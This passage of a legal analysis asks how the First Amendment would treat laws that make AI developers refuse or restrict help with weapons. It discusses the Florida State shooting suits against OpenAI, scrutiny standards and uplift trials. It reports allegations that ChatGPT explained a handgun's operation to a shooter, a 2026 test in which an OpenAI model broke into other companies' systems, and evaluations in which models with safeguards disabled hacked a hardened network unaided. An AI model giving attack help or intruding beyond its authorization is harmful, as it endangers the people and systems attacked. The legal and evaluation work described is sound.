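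*Stevens* leaves a little room for a new exception, because the Court accepted that history might reveal unprotected categories it had not yet identified. A government can point to a long history of punishing people who aid crimes, but a tradition of banning technical information regardless of the speaker's intent would be much harder to show. Section 842(p) is weak evidence of one, because it dates only from 1999 and requires proof of the speaker's intent or knowledge. Even when the Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it did not call the training unprotected.

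### What a developer knows

A model's answer may help an attacker as much as a human accomplice's advice would, but these doctrines also depend on the state of mind of whoever gave the help. Nobody at the company reads most conversations before the model answers. Executives may know that some users will seek help with weapons, and may even have a good estimate of how many, without knowing who those users are.

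| Rule | State of mind required | Typical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Intent to produce imminent lawbreaking | Does not want it |
| Aiding and abetting | Intent to help the crime succeed | Does not want it |
| Section 842(p), by intent | Intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence | Does not want it |
| Section 842(p), by knowledge | Knowledge that this recipient plans such a crime | Seldom knows who is planning what |
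| Negligence | None, only a failure to take reasonable care | Could well be careless |

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, considers how an AI company's liability might depend on its state of mind. He thinks it possible that courts would hold an ordinary publisher liable for knowingly distributing crime-facilitating speech, and if so, they might treat an AI company the same way. He thinks liability for negligence is unlikely. If the law required a purpose to help criminals, the company would not be liable unless the employees responsible for the software were deliberately promoting crime.

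A government might reply that the user's state of mind matters more. If the main First Amendment interest in a chatbot's answer is the user's right to receive it, a user who wants it to commit murder has a very weak claim. This argument would work well in a case about one proven attacker, but it would do little to defend a law that also blocks virologists, whose right to receive the answer does not depend on the attacker's intentions.

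### Warnings, stated plans and recklessness

Developers know something about how people use their models. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, and users, victims and researchers report problems afterwards. The question is whether enough of these warnings can amount to the required knowledge or intent.

General warnings that some users will do harm are probably not enough to make a company liable for aiding them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of aiding the group. The companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. It said the relatives were complaining mainly about "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. In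 2025 the Court also dismissed Mexico's claim that American gunmakers aided traffickers by selling through dealers they knew to be unreliable.

A chatbot is less passive than a social network because it composes the help itself. That weakens the comparison with *Taamneh* but does not establish intent. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay for the free speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) accepts that repeated warnings could help show that a developer should have foreseen some harm, but denies that they show the developer intended it.

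In *Taamneh* and the gunmakers' case, the Supreme Court interpreted statutes and did not decide what the First Amendment requires. A legislature could therefore write a rule based on knowledge alone, but courts would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allows it.

A warning about one person is more serious. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a court for an emergency order against OpenAI because she feared one of its users. The *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) says the company was on notice because her lawyers had given it both her identity and the user's. If a developer keeps helping a named user after receiving credible evidence that he is planning an attack, it begins to look like the chemist helping his friend.

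The user may also reveal the plan to the model. Tone describes a stranger who hears that someone plans to rob a particular bank, coaches him through it and suggests where to hide the money. The stranger is a collaborator. A chatbot could give the same coaching, but a company normally knows what its employees know, and perhaps no employee has seen the conversation. A court would have to decide whether a company "knows" whatever a user types into its model. If only an employee's knowledge counts, a developer could reduce its legal risk by having fewer people review suspicious conversations.

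A legislature could avoid that problem by requiring a model to refuse once a user says they intend to attack someone. Such a law would burden very little legitimate speech, and a court could probably justify it by analogy with laws against aiding a crime. But an attacker could evade it by not mentioning their plans, or by claiming to be writing a thriller.

A recklessness standard would cover more conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, some of which she found threatening. The Supreme Court held that a state can punish threats if the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see them as threats of violence. A developer might be similarly reckless if it released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model gave serious help with weapons.

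*Counterman* supports that argument only modestly. The Court held that recklessness is enough for threats, but said incitement requires more because laws against it can easily suppress political dissent. Rules about dangerous information can similarly suppress teaching and research. Someone who makes a reckless threat also knows what he wrote and to whom, while a developer has not seen the model's answer or the user.

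Volokh suggests a possible compromise in his discussion of nonconsensual sexual images. He thinks a developer could be liable if it knows that people are using its product to make such images and fails to take reasonable measures that would not unduly interfere with protected material. A similar rule for weapons would require the developer to know about a pattern of misuse, rather than one user's plan. The weakness of this analogy is that the images may be unprotected, while much dangerous technical information is probably protected.

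### The Florida shooting cases

Florida courts may soon have to apply some of these ideas to real conversations. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty to murder. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he talked with ChatGPT about earlier attacks, how much attention a school shooting would attract and when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that, minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun.

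Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She argues that OpenAI knew something like this would happen. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not encouraged illegal activity and had given factual information that was widely available on the internet, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*.

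*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports OpenAI's account, describing the answers as neutral information given in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Another suit over the shooting, quoted by News From The States, focuses more on the overall pattern of conversation. It alleges that ChatGPT's design kept Ikner engaged instead of interrupting him when he was plainly showing paranoia, delusion and hostility.

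OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised the First Amendment, and Joshi answered in October that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The same month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three more suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

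A private suit can raise a First Amendment question because a court has to enforce any award. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned an Alabama jury's $500,000 award to an official over a newspaper advertisement.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further than the families by announcing a criminal investigation in April 2026. In Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, he says that Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, and that prosecutors would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person. But a person who answered Ikner's questions without realizing what he planned would not be guilty of aiding him. Someone who had followed all of his conversations might have guessed his plan, but OpenAI says it did not know.

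On June 1 Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General alleges deceptive and unfair business practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The deception claims may be the easiest to reconcile with the First Amendment because they concern OpenAI's advertising of ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and a state may punish misleading advertising whether or not a chatbot's answers are protected. The negligence and defective design claims come closer to holding OpenAI liable for the answers themselves.

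OpenAI's lawyers had the case in federal court until September, when a judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). That ruling did not concern free speech. On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County to halt development at OpenAI (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment defence as of early December 2026.

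The shooting cases are an imperfect test of a law requiring AI models to refuse. No law had required OpenAI to withhold particular answers, and the conversations concerned an ordinary handgun and a public building, not specialized weapons knowledge. If OpenAI wins because the information was widely available, a government could still argue that tailored troubleshooting is different. If it wins because it did not know Ikner's plan, the ruling would also help developers in weapons cases.

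### Model laws that ignore the developer's state of mind

A legislature could add section 842(p)'s intent and knowledge requirements to the output ban, so that a developer would break the law only by intending an attack or knowingly helping someone who planned one. Courts would probably uphold that version, but it would rarely apply to a mainstream developer. The output ban as written applies regardless of what the developer knew, so it restricts a good deal of speech outside the unprotected categories.

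Strict liability can be unconstitutional even when the speech is unprotected. Los Angeles punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would have sold only the books they had time to inspect. An AI developer cannot inspect every answer either, so strict liability would give it a similar reason to block whole subjects. Unlike the booksellers, it can use software to screen every answer, though the software will make some mistakes.

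Courts have also been reluctant to impose a similar duty of care on people who publish information. Tone recounts how two mushroom hunters in the Ninth Circuit case needed liver transplants after relying on the encyclopedia. The court refused to require the publisher to check the book's contents, partly out of concern for free speech. A statute would create that duty, but the free speech concern would remain.

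One precedent supports such a duty. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an award against *Soldier of Fortune* magazine for printing a "gun for hire" advertisement that a client used to arrange a murder. The court accepted liability for negligence because the advertisement was obviously dangerous on its face. The danger of a model's step-by-step help with an unmistakable weapon might be equally obvious to someone at the company who read it, but the danger of troubleshooting that looks like ordinary laboratory advice would not be.

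Release approval and the access rule depend even less on anyone's state of mind. An agency deciding whether to approve a model cannot know what future users will intend. The access rule does depend on who is asking, but an unlicensed user may be a graduate student with no criminal plans, and denying her an answer cannot be justified as punishing an accomplice.

No First Amendment exception comes close to covering the textbook explanation of a disease. The attack program is harder to classify because defenders can use it too. An agent's break-in is probably not speech, so regulating it requires no exception. Tone adds that ordinary liability law already covers the kind of damage an OpenAI model did when it broke into other companies' systems during a 2026 test.

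## Which standard of review would apply

If a court accepts that a chatbot's answers are speech and that no First Amendment exception covers help with weapons, the developer and the government would next argue about the level of scrutiny. The output ban looks content-based, which normally means strict scrutiny, but the government could offer several reasons for a milder test. It could also accept strict scrutiny and rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, a 2010 case about support for terrorist groups that it won under a demanding standard.

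### Why the output ban looks content-based

The leading case on content-based laws is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let political signs be large and stay up for months, but a church's signs giving directions to its Sunday service had to be small and could go up only 12 hours beforehand. The town had nothing against the church, but the Supreme Court struck down the rules because they treated signs differently depending on what they said. Under *Reed*, a law that restricts speech based on its subject faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motives are good.

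The output ban also depends on what an answer says. A model may explain how to make yoghurt but not how to do anything on the legislature's list. That makes the ban content-based under *Reed*, even though the legislature only wants to prevent attacks.

Unlike Colorado's law on conversion therapy, the ban at least doesn't favor one viewpoint over another. It would block help with a weapon whatever the user's politics.

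*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the decision on doctors' prescribing records that Defense Distributed cited, makes it harder for the government to argue that technical facts deserve less protection. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing but let researchers have them. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it. The Court said the law would fail even under the milder test for commercial speech. It also saw a strong argument that the records themselves were speech, but did not need to decide that.

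### Whether the law targets what an answer does

The government could reply that it objects to the effects of help with weapons, not to any idea the help expresses. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, gives this reply some support. He writes that for at least half a century courts have treated limits on spreading instructions as limits on expressive conduct, which receive intermediate scrutiny. He thinks a law that stopped AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder-for-hire "would have doctrinal support".

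The test for expressive conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The government wanted people to keep their cards, and a burnt card is useless whether or not anyone understands the protest. The comparison with weapons instructions is weak because they do no harm until someone understands them, and the government wants to block them for what they tell the reader.

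*Reed* also counts against the argument about function, because it treated some rules that define speech by its function or purpose as content-based. The Court softened this in a 2022 case about Austin, Texas, which barred companies from putting digital screens on billboards that advertised things located elsewhere. An inspector had to read a billboard to apply the rule, but the Court considered the rule content-neutral because it depended on location, not subject. So the output ban would not be content-based just because an official had to read a chatbot's answer to apply it, but it probably would be because the legislature listed the kinds of help it forbids.

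A related argument is that a future attack is a side effect of the answer. In 1986 the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open because the city was worried about nearby crime and property values rather than the films. But the Court has since said that listeners' reactions are not a neutral reason to restrict speech. An attack that depends on a reader following instructions looks more like a listener's reaction than a fall in property values.

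The argument about function is stronger for the attack program, since the court in *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on software that unlocked DVDs. It is weakest for the textbook explanation, which only informs the reader.

### Whether the law is a product-safety rule

A government could also compare the output ban to a product safety rule, such as a rule that toasters must not catch fire. A safety rule might affect speech incidentally, for instance by raising the price of a product that people use to write. But the output ban would treat a model as defective because of what its answers tell people, not because of a physical fault like bad wiring.

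Colorado tried a similar argument in *Chiles v. Salazar*, and it failed. The lower courts had applied rational-basis review because they thought the state's ban on conversion therapy affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court reversed, and refused to give professionals' speech less protection than anyone else's. It sent the case back without finally deciding whether the law was constitutional as applied to Chiles. The trial court must now apply strict scrutiny, according to a case brief by the legal media company CAFE, which expects Colorado to struggle.

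If a state can't relabel a licensed counsellor's advice as treatment, it will have trouble relabelling a chatbot's answers as a product. NetChoice, the trade association that challenged the Florida and Texas social media laws, says the "labeling game" is over for laws on online speech, though it has an interest in reading *Chiles* broadly. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the decision would be read broadly and might leave states unable to regulate any treatment that consists of talking.

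*Chiles* still leaves room for laws that burden speech incidentally. The Supreme Court described two kinds:

- laws that restrict speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband
- laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a ban on outdoor fires that happens to stop someone burning a flag

A government would try to fit the output ban into the first kind. The counsellor's clients wanted to do something lawful, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice, whereas building a biological weapon is a serious crime. But the Court looked for a close causal link between the speech and a crime, and most people who ask about pathogens are not planning one. The argument would therefore work when a user plainly wants troubleshooting help for an attack, but not when the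 virologist asks for help.

Another passage in *Chiles* may support the duty of care. Colorado had compared its ban to malpractice suits, which also penalize professionals for what they say. The Court replied that a patient who sues must prove that the professional breached a duty and that the breach caused an injury, and that these requirements leave more room for protected speech. Colorado could fine a counsellor without that proof. The output ban is similar because it penalizes an answer even if it hurts nobody, whereas the duty of care makes a developer liable only if it was careless and harm followed.

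### What the TikTok case decided

A government arguing for intermediate scrutiny would probably cite *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied that standard to a federal security law. The law barred American companies from distributing or updating the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok could not arrange a sale in the 270 days allowed, so the law amounted to a ban on a platform with more than 170 million American users.

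The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. It held that the law was content-neutral because Congress was worried that China would collect sensitive data about Americans, a concern unrelated to what anyone said in a video. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

The case helps less with mandated refusals than it may seem to. The Supreme Court observed that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech, whereas a developer can comply with the output ban only by changing what its model says. *TikTok* would be a better precedent for laws that don't depend on what models tell people, such as one that made developers guard their model weights against foreign spies, or one that barred companies under a hostile government's control from offering chatbots.

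The justices also stressed that their decision was narrow, since they had heard argument only a week earlier and wanted to be cautious with new technology. A government might cite that caution as a reason to relax the usual rules for AI. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on the 2011 decision about violent video games, which he calls a "formidable bulwark" against weakening free speech for new media. The caution in *TikTok* also concerned how much the Court should decide at once, and it did not lead the justices to adopt a lower standard.

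### Whether it matters who gets the help

The government could make a different argument for the access rule: because some users can still get weapons help, the rule regulates who receives information rather than the information itself. That is only partly true, because users need verification or a licence only for the help on the list. Vermont's law in *Sorrell* also let some people have the records and not others, and the Supreme Court struck it down.

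*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the case on Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, is more helpful to the government. The appeals court had applied only rational-basis review, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, and the Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied the stricter test of intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that children have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may require proof of age. Adults have a right to see it, but no right to avoid proving their age.

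The government would defend the access rule by arguing that attackers have no right to weapons help and that checking users is the way to keep them out. But *Paxton* concerned speech that was already unprotected for children. If weapons help falls under no exception, adults have a right to receive it with or without a licence. Almost any adult can also prove their age with an identity card, while a graduate student may have no way to qualify for a licence.

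How the developer verifies people could therefore affect the level of scrutiny. If the developer only had to confirm users' identities before letting them in, the rule would look much more like the one in Texas. It would also stop fewer attackers, since an attacker may be willing to give his real name.

### The law against supporting terrorist groups

The closest precedent for a ban on weapons help is the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The case concerned a federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated as a terrorist organization. Support includes training and expert advice as well as money and explosives. Congress defined training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice as advice based on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge.

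The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, whose insurgency in Turkey had killed more than 22,000 people. The Project and its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired judge, hoped to teach PKK members how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan group known for suicide bombings. The plaintiffs sued in 1998, before anyone had prosecuted them, and the case took 12 years.

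Each side took a position that the Court thought extreme. The plaintiffs said Congress had banned pure political speech. The Court disagreed, because the plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked about the PKK and could even join it. The government said the statute regulated only conduct and asked for the *O'Brien* test. The Court rejected that too, because Fertig wanted to speak to the PKK, and the statute let him share general knowledge but not teach a specific skill. The statute therefore regulated speech based on its content, and the government had to meet "a more demanding standard".

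The same reasoning would apply to the output ban, because both laws let a speaker discuss a subject generally but not give specialized help with it. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court cited the material-support statute as an example of a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose, and contrasted it with the law on TikTok. That citation is probably the best answer to a government's claim that its ban regulates function.

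But the government won *Humanitarian Law Project*. The Supreme Court accepted that even peaceful help can further terrorism, because it frees a group's money and people for violence, makes the group look legitimate, and angers allies such as Turkey. The PKK might also misuse the lessons themselves, for example by opening peace talks to gain time to rearm.

Most of this was prediction. The Court relied on a finding by Congress, and a sworn statement by a State Department official, that any contribution to these groups helps their crimes. It said that judges know less than the other branches about threats to the country, so the government did not have to prove every link between a lesson and an attack. The Court deferred only on the facts, not on the meaning of the First Amendment.

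Justice Breyer dissented, joined by two colleagues. He would have applied strict scrutiny, and he thought the government had shown no evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to violence. But he distinguished such teaching from gifts of money, food or "computer training", which a group could more easily use for violence. His objection would therefore be weaker against a ban on technical help with weapons, because the connection between a weapon and an attack is obvious, while the government needed a chain of inferences to connect Fertig's lessons to terrorism.

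The majority in *Humanitarian Law Project* never called its standard strict scrutiny, and for years it was unclear whether the government had passed that test or a slightly easier one. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court described the earlier decision as one that demanded strict scrutiny, so lower courts can now treat it as a case in which a content-based law survived the hardest test. The government can also cite a lower court's ruling on the TikTok law. The appeals court in Washington assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law, before the Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny.

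### Whether an anonymous user fits the precedent

The Supreme Court limited its decision in *Humanitarian Law Project*. It did not suggest that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists, or extend the statute's ban to groups inside the United States. The statute was also narrower than a general ban on weapons help would be.

The material-support law covered only support for foreign groups on an official list. The list had 30 groups in 1997, and a listed group could ask a court to remove it. An anonymous chatbot user might belong to one of these groups or might be a teenager in Ohio with no link to any of them, and the output ban would apply to both.

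The speaker also had to know that the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism. Fertig knew this about the PKK. The Court did not require intent to further terrorism, which makes the statute easier to violate than the law on aiding and abetting. But the output ban would penalize a developer even though it seldom knows anything about an anonymous user's connections.

A chatbot comes closest to meeting the coordination limit. People could write whatever they liked in support of the PKK on their own, and committed a crime only if they provided support to the group, for instance by working under its direction. A chatbot answers one person at that person's request and adjusts its help as the person reports back. The Court quoted a dictionary that defines a service as an act done for someone's benefit or at their command, which describes a chatbot's reply fairly well but not a textbook. A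 developer that posts model weights for anyone to download also acts more like an independent publisher. Still, the coordination that worried the Court was with a known terrorist group, and responding to a stranger is a much looser relationship.

Congress could write a narrower law that meets all three limits. The law might forbid developers from giving weapons help to anyone they know is acting for a designated foreign group. Courts would very likely uphold such a law, and the material-support statute may already forbid this kind of help. But the law would do little about attackers who hide who they are or work alone.

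*Humanitarian Law Project* therefore does not settle whether the output ban is constitutional. The government would mainly use it to argue that courts should defer to its view of the facts. Congress would have a stronger claim to that deference than a state legislature, because the Court based it on the federal government's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. If California and Congress passed the same output ban, both laws would probably face strict scrutiny, but judges might trust Congress's account of the danger more.

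### The likely standard for each model law

| Model law | Likely standard | Best argument for a milder one |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | Strict scrutiny | It targets what the help does, especially when the help is working software |
| Duty of care | Probably strict scrutiny | A developer pays only if it was careless and someone was hurt |
| Release approval | Probably strict scrutiny, plus the rules on prior restraint | It licenses a product, and model weights may not be speech |
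| Access rule | Uncertain, with strict scrutiny somewhat more likely | It only checks who the user is, as Texas did in *Paxton* |

The duty of care is hard to classify because courts don't usually describe negligence suits in terms of levels of scrutiny. The model law specifically mentions help with weapons, so it is content-based as written. A general duty to make products reasonably safe would look more neutral, but in *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Chiles*, the Supreme Court asked how a law applied to the speech at issue. A suit over the information in a chatbot's answer would still penalize the developer for content.

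Legal writers disagree most about release approval. Paradis objects most strongly to laws on the models themselves. He argues that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny because a model's weights encode a vast body of human speech, which its developers selected and arranged much as an editor would. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis responds to the objection that weights do not state any particular idea by saying that music doesn't either, yet has full protection.

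In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build and run a model but not its weights, while Paradis would give weights more protection than algorithms. Mark and Scher also expect that, even if the First Amendment does apply, courts would let the government require approval before a model is released, provided that developers get proper procedural protections.

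A court could accept Mark and Scher's view of weights and still apply strict scrutiny to the model law on release approval. The agency would approve or reject a model based on which questions the model refuses, so the law would depend on content even if the weights were not speech. An approval system that tested only whether a developer could protect its weights from theft would avoid that problem.

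The standard could also vary within a single law. A ban on AI agents breaking into computer systems would probably face only rational-basis review, because the intrusion is conduct. If the same law blocked a textbook explanation, a student who asked for it could still insist on strict scrutiny for that part. A legislature that wants to protect its rule on agents might therefore put it in a separate section, so that a court could strike down the rest of the law and leave that rule in place.

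## Whether the government could prove the danger and the fit

If strict scrutiny applied to the output ban, the government would need evidence that the ban serves a compelling interest, that answers from AI models contribute to attacks, and that no law less restrictive of speech would work as well.

For biological weapons, the government's interest is easy to establish. A contagious agent could kill far more people than the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. A judge is unlikely to make the government wait for such an attack, even if a developer points out that biological attacks are rare. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that found biological agents in only 0.02% of terrorist attacks.

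Cyberattacks vary much more in severity. Some could kill people by shutting down a hospital or a power grid, but many are ordinary thefts. A legislature could address this by covering only help with attacks above some threshold of harm, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### What the Supreme Court accepts as proof

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the case about violent video games, California relied on studies that linked the games to aggression in children. The Supreme Court said the state had to identify an actual problem and had failed to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. Most of the studies showed only a correlation, and the effects were about as large as those of watching Bugs Bunny cartoons. California argued that its legislature could base a prediction of harm on conflicting research. The Court rejected that argument because under strict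 scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

A year earlier, in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court had accepted the government's predictions about terrorism without requiring proof of every causal link. Biological weapons are closer to terrorism than to video games, so a government would ask for the same deference. But courts might not give it to a state legislature, or to a law about what chatbots tell anonymous users. Even a law passed by Congress would be more likely to survive with good evidence behind it.

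The most useful evidence comes from trials that measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. Researchers can assign people to the groups at random, so a good trial can show causation, not just correlation. It can't show that anyone would go on to carry out an attack, but a court couldn't reasonably demand an experiment that did.

### Trials with novices in biology

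*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial, which found no clear effect from AI access. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

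The trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of them than of the people without AI completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal, and under *Brown* that uncertainty counts against the government.

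Earlier hands-on evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein fragment.

The models looked much more capable when answering test questions. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the larger trial. Novices may not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong, and some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

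AI helped novices far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so the comparison with them is less reliable than the comparison between the two novice groups.

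These trials suggest that in mid-2025 a model could give novices a lot of knowledge they lacked, but not the practical skill to use it. That limit matters less for an attacker who already has the skill. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents let expert users test many more biological designs than before. A government that relied on trials with novices might therefore miss how much models help skilled attackers.

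Uplift also does not necessarily lead to an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. A court following *Brown* might not accept such a prediction.

### What developers have found

AI companies also test their own models, and their findings might be the government's best evidence about recent ones. As of July 2025, only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported a trial comparing people with and without AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting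 uplift as notable.

Later results were more worrying but still mixed. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which people using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier Claude model. In a separate trial on catastrophic attacks, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

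Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) went further, saying the company's tests showed that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. If Anthropic challenged the output ban, government lawyers would quote that statement against it. The company's lawyers could reply that a cautious safety assessment of what a model could do is weaker evidence than a trial showing what people did with it.

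The danger also depends on the model. Anthropic thinks its less capable Sonnet 5 provides limited uplift, though it is uncertain about this. The output ban applies to every developer and every model, including many for which the government would have little evidence of danger. A ban limited to models that had shown serious uplift in testing would be much easier to defend.

### The December 2026 cyber tests

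The evidence about cyberattacks is more recent and more dramatic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body known as AISI, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
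|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | n/a | n/a |

No human helped the models, which built or repaired some of their own tools. But the conditions favoured them, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also notes that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. That last limitation may help a government's case, since the results show what the models can do without those safeguards.

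*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

AISI did not compare attackers with and without a model. But someone with no training could hardly break into a hardened network alone, and the model needed no help. A court would probably find this enough to show that an unrestricted agent makes serious intrusions easier.

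The evidence therefore best supports restricting agents that carry out intrusions. The government needs the evidence least there, because a break-in is probably not speech. The evidence gives some support to a ban on writing attack programs for users, since a model that can build its own tools can presumably write one for a user. It gives very little support to a ban on explaining how a type of software flaw works.

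### Whether the information is already public

A developer would argue that its models only repeat what people can find elsewhere, as OpenAI does in the Florida shooting cases. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A newspaper had printed a rape victim's name after a sheriff's department left a report naming her in its pressroom. The Court overturned a jury's award against the newspaper, partly because punishing someone for repeating available information does little to keep it private.

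The government would reply that a large collection of public facts is less useful than the one fact a person needs. The Supreme Court accepted a similar point in another 1989 case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists wanted the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record and argued that the entries were already in public files. The Court let the FBI withhold the summary because searching courthouses across the country is very different from reading everything in one place. That case concerned a statute on access to government records, so it offers only an analogy.

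The trials provide some direct evidence that AI helps novices do more than they could with public information alone, because the comparison groups could use the whole internet. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI improved novices' scores on seven of eight tests. On the remaining test, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the novices with AI did no better than the others (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed AI's advantage, though a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected that test. If they are right, much of a model's value lies in finding the right source and working out what matters in it.

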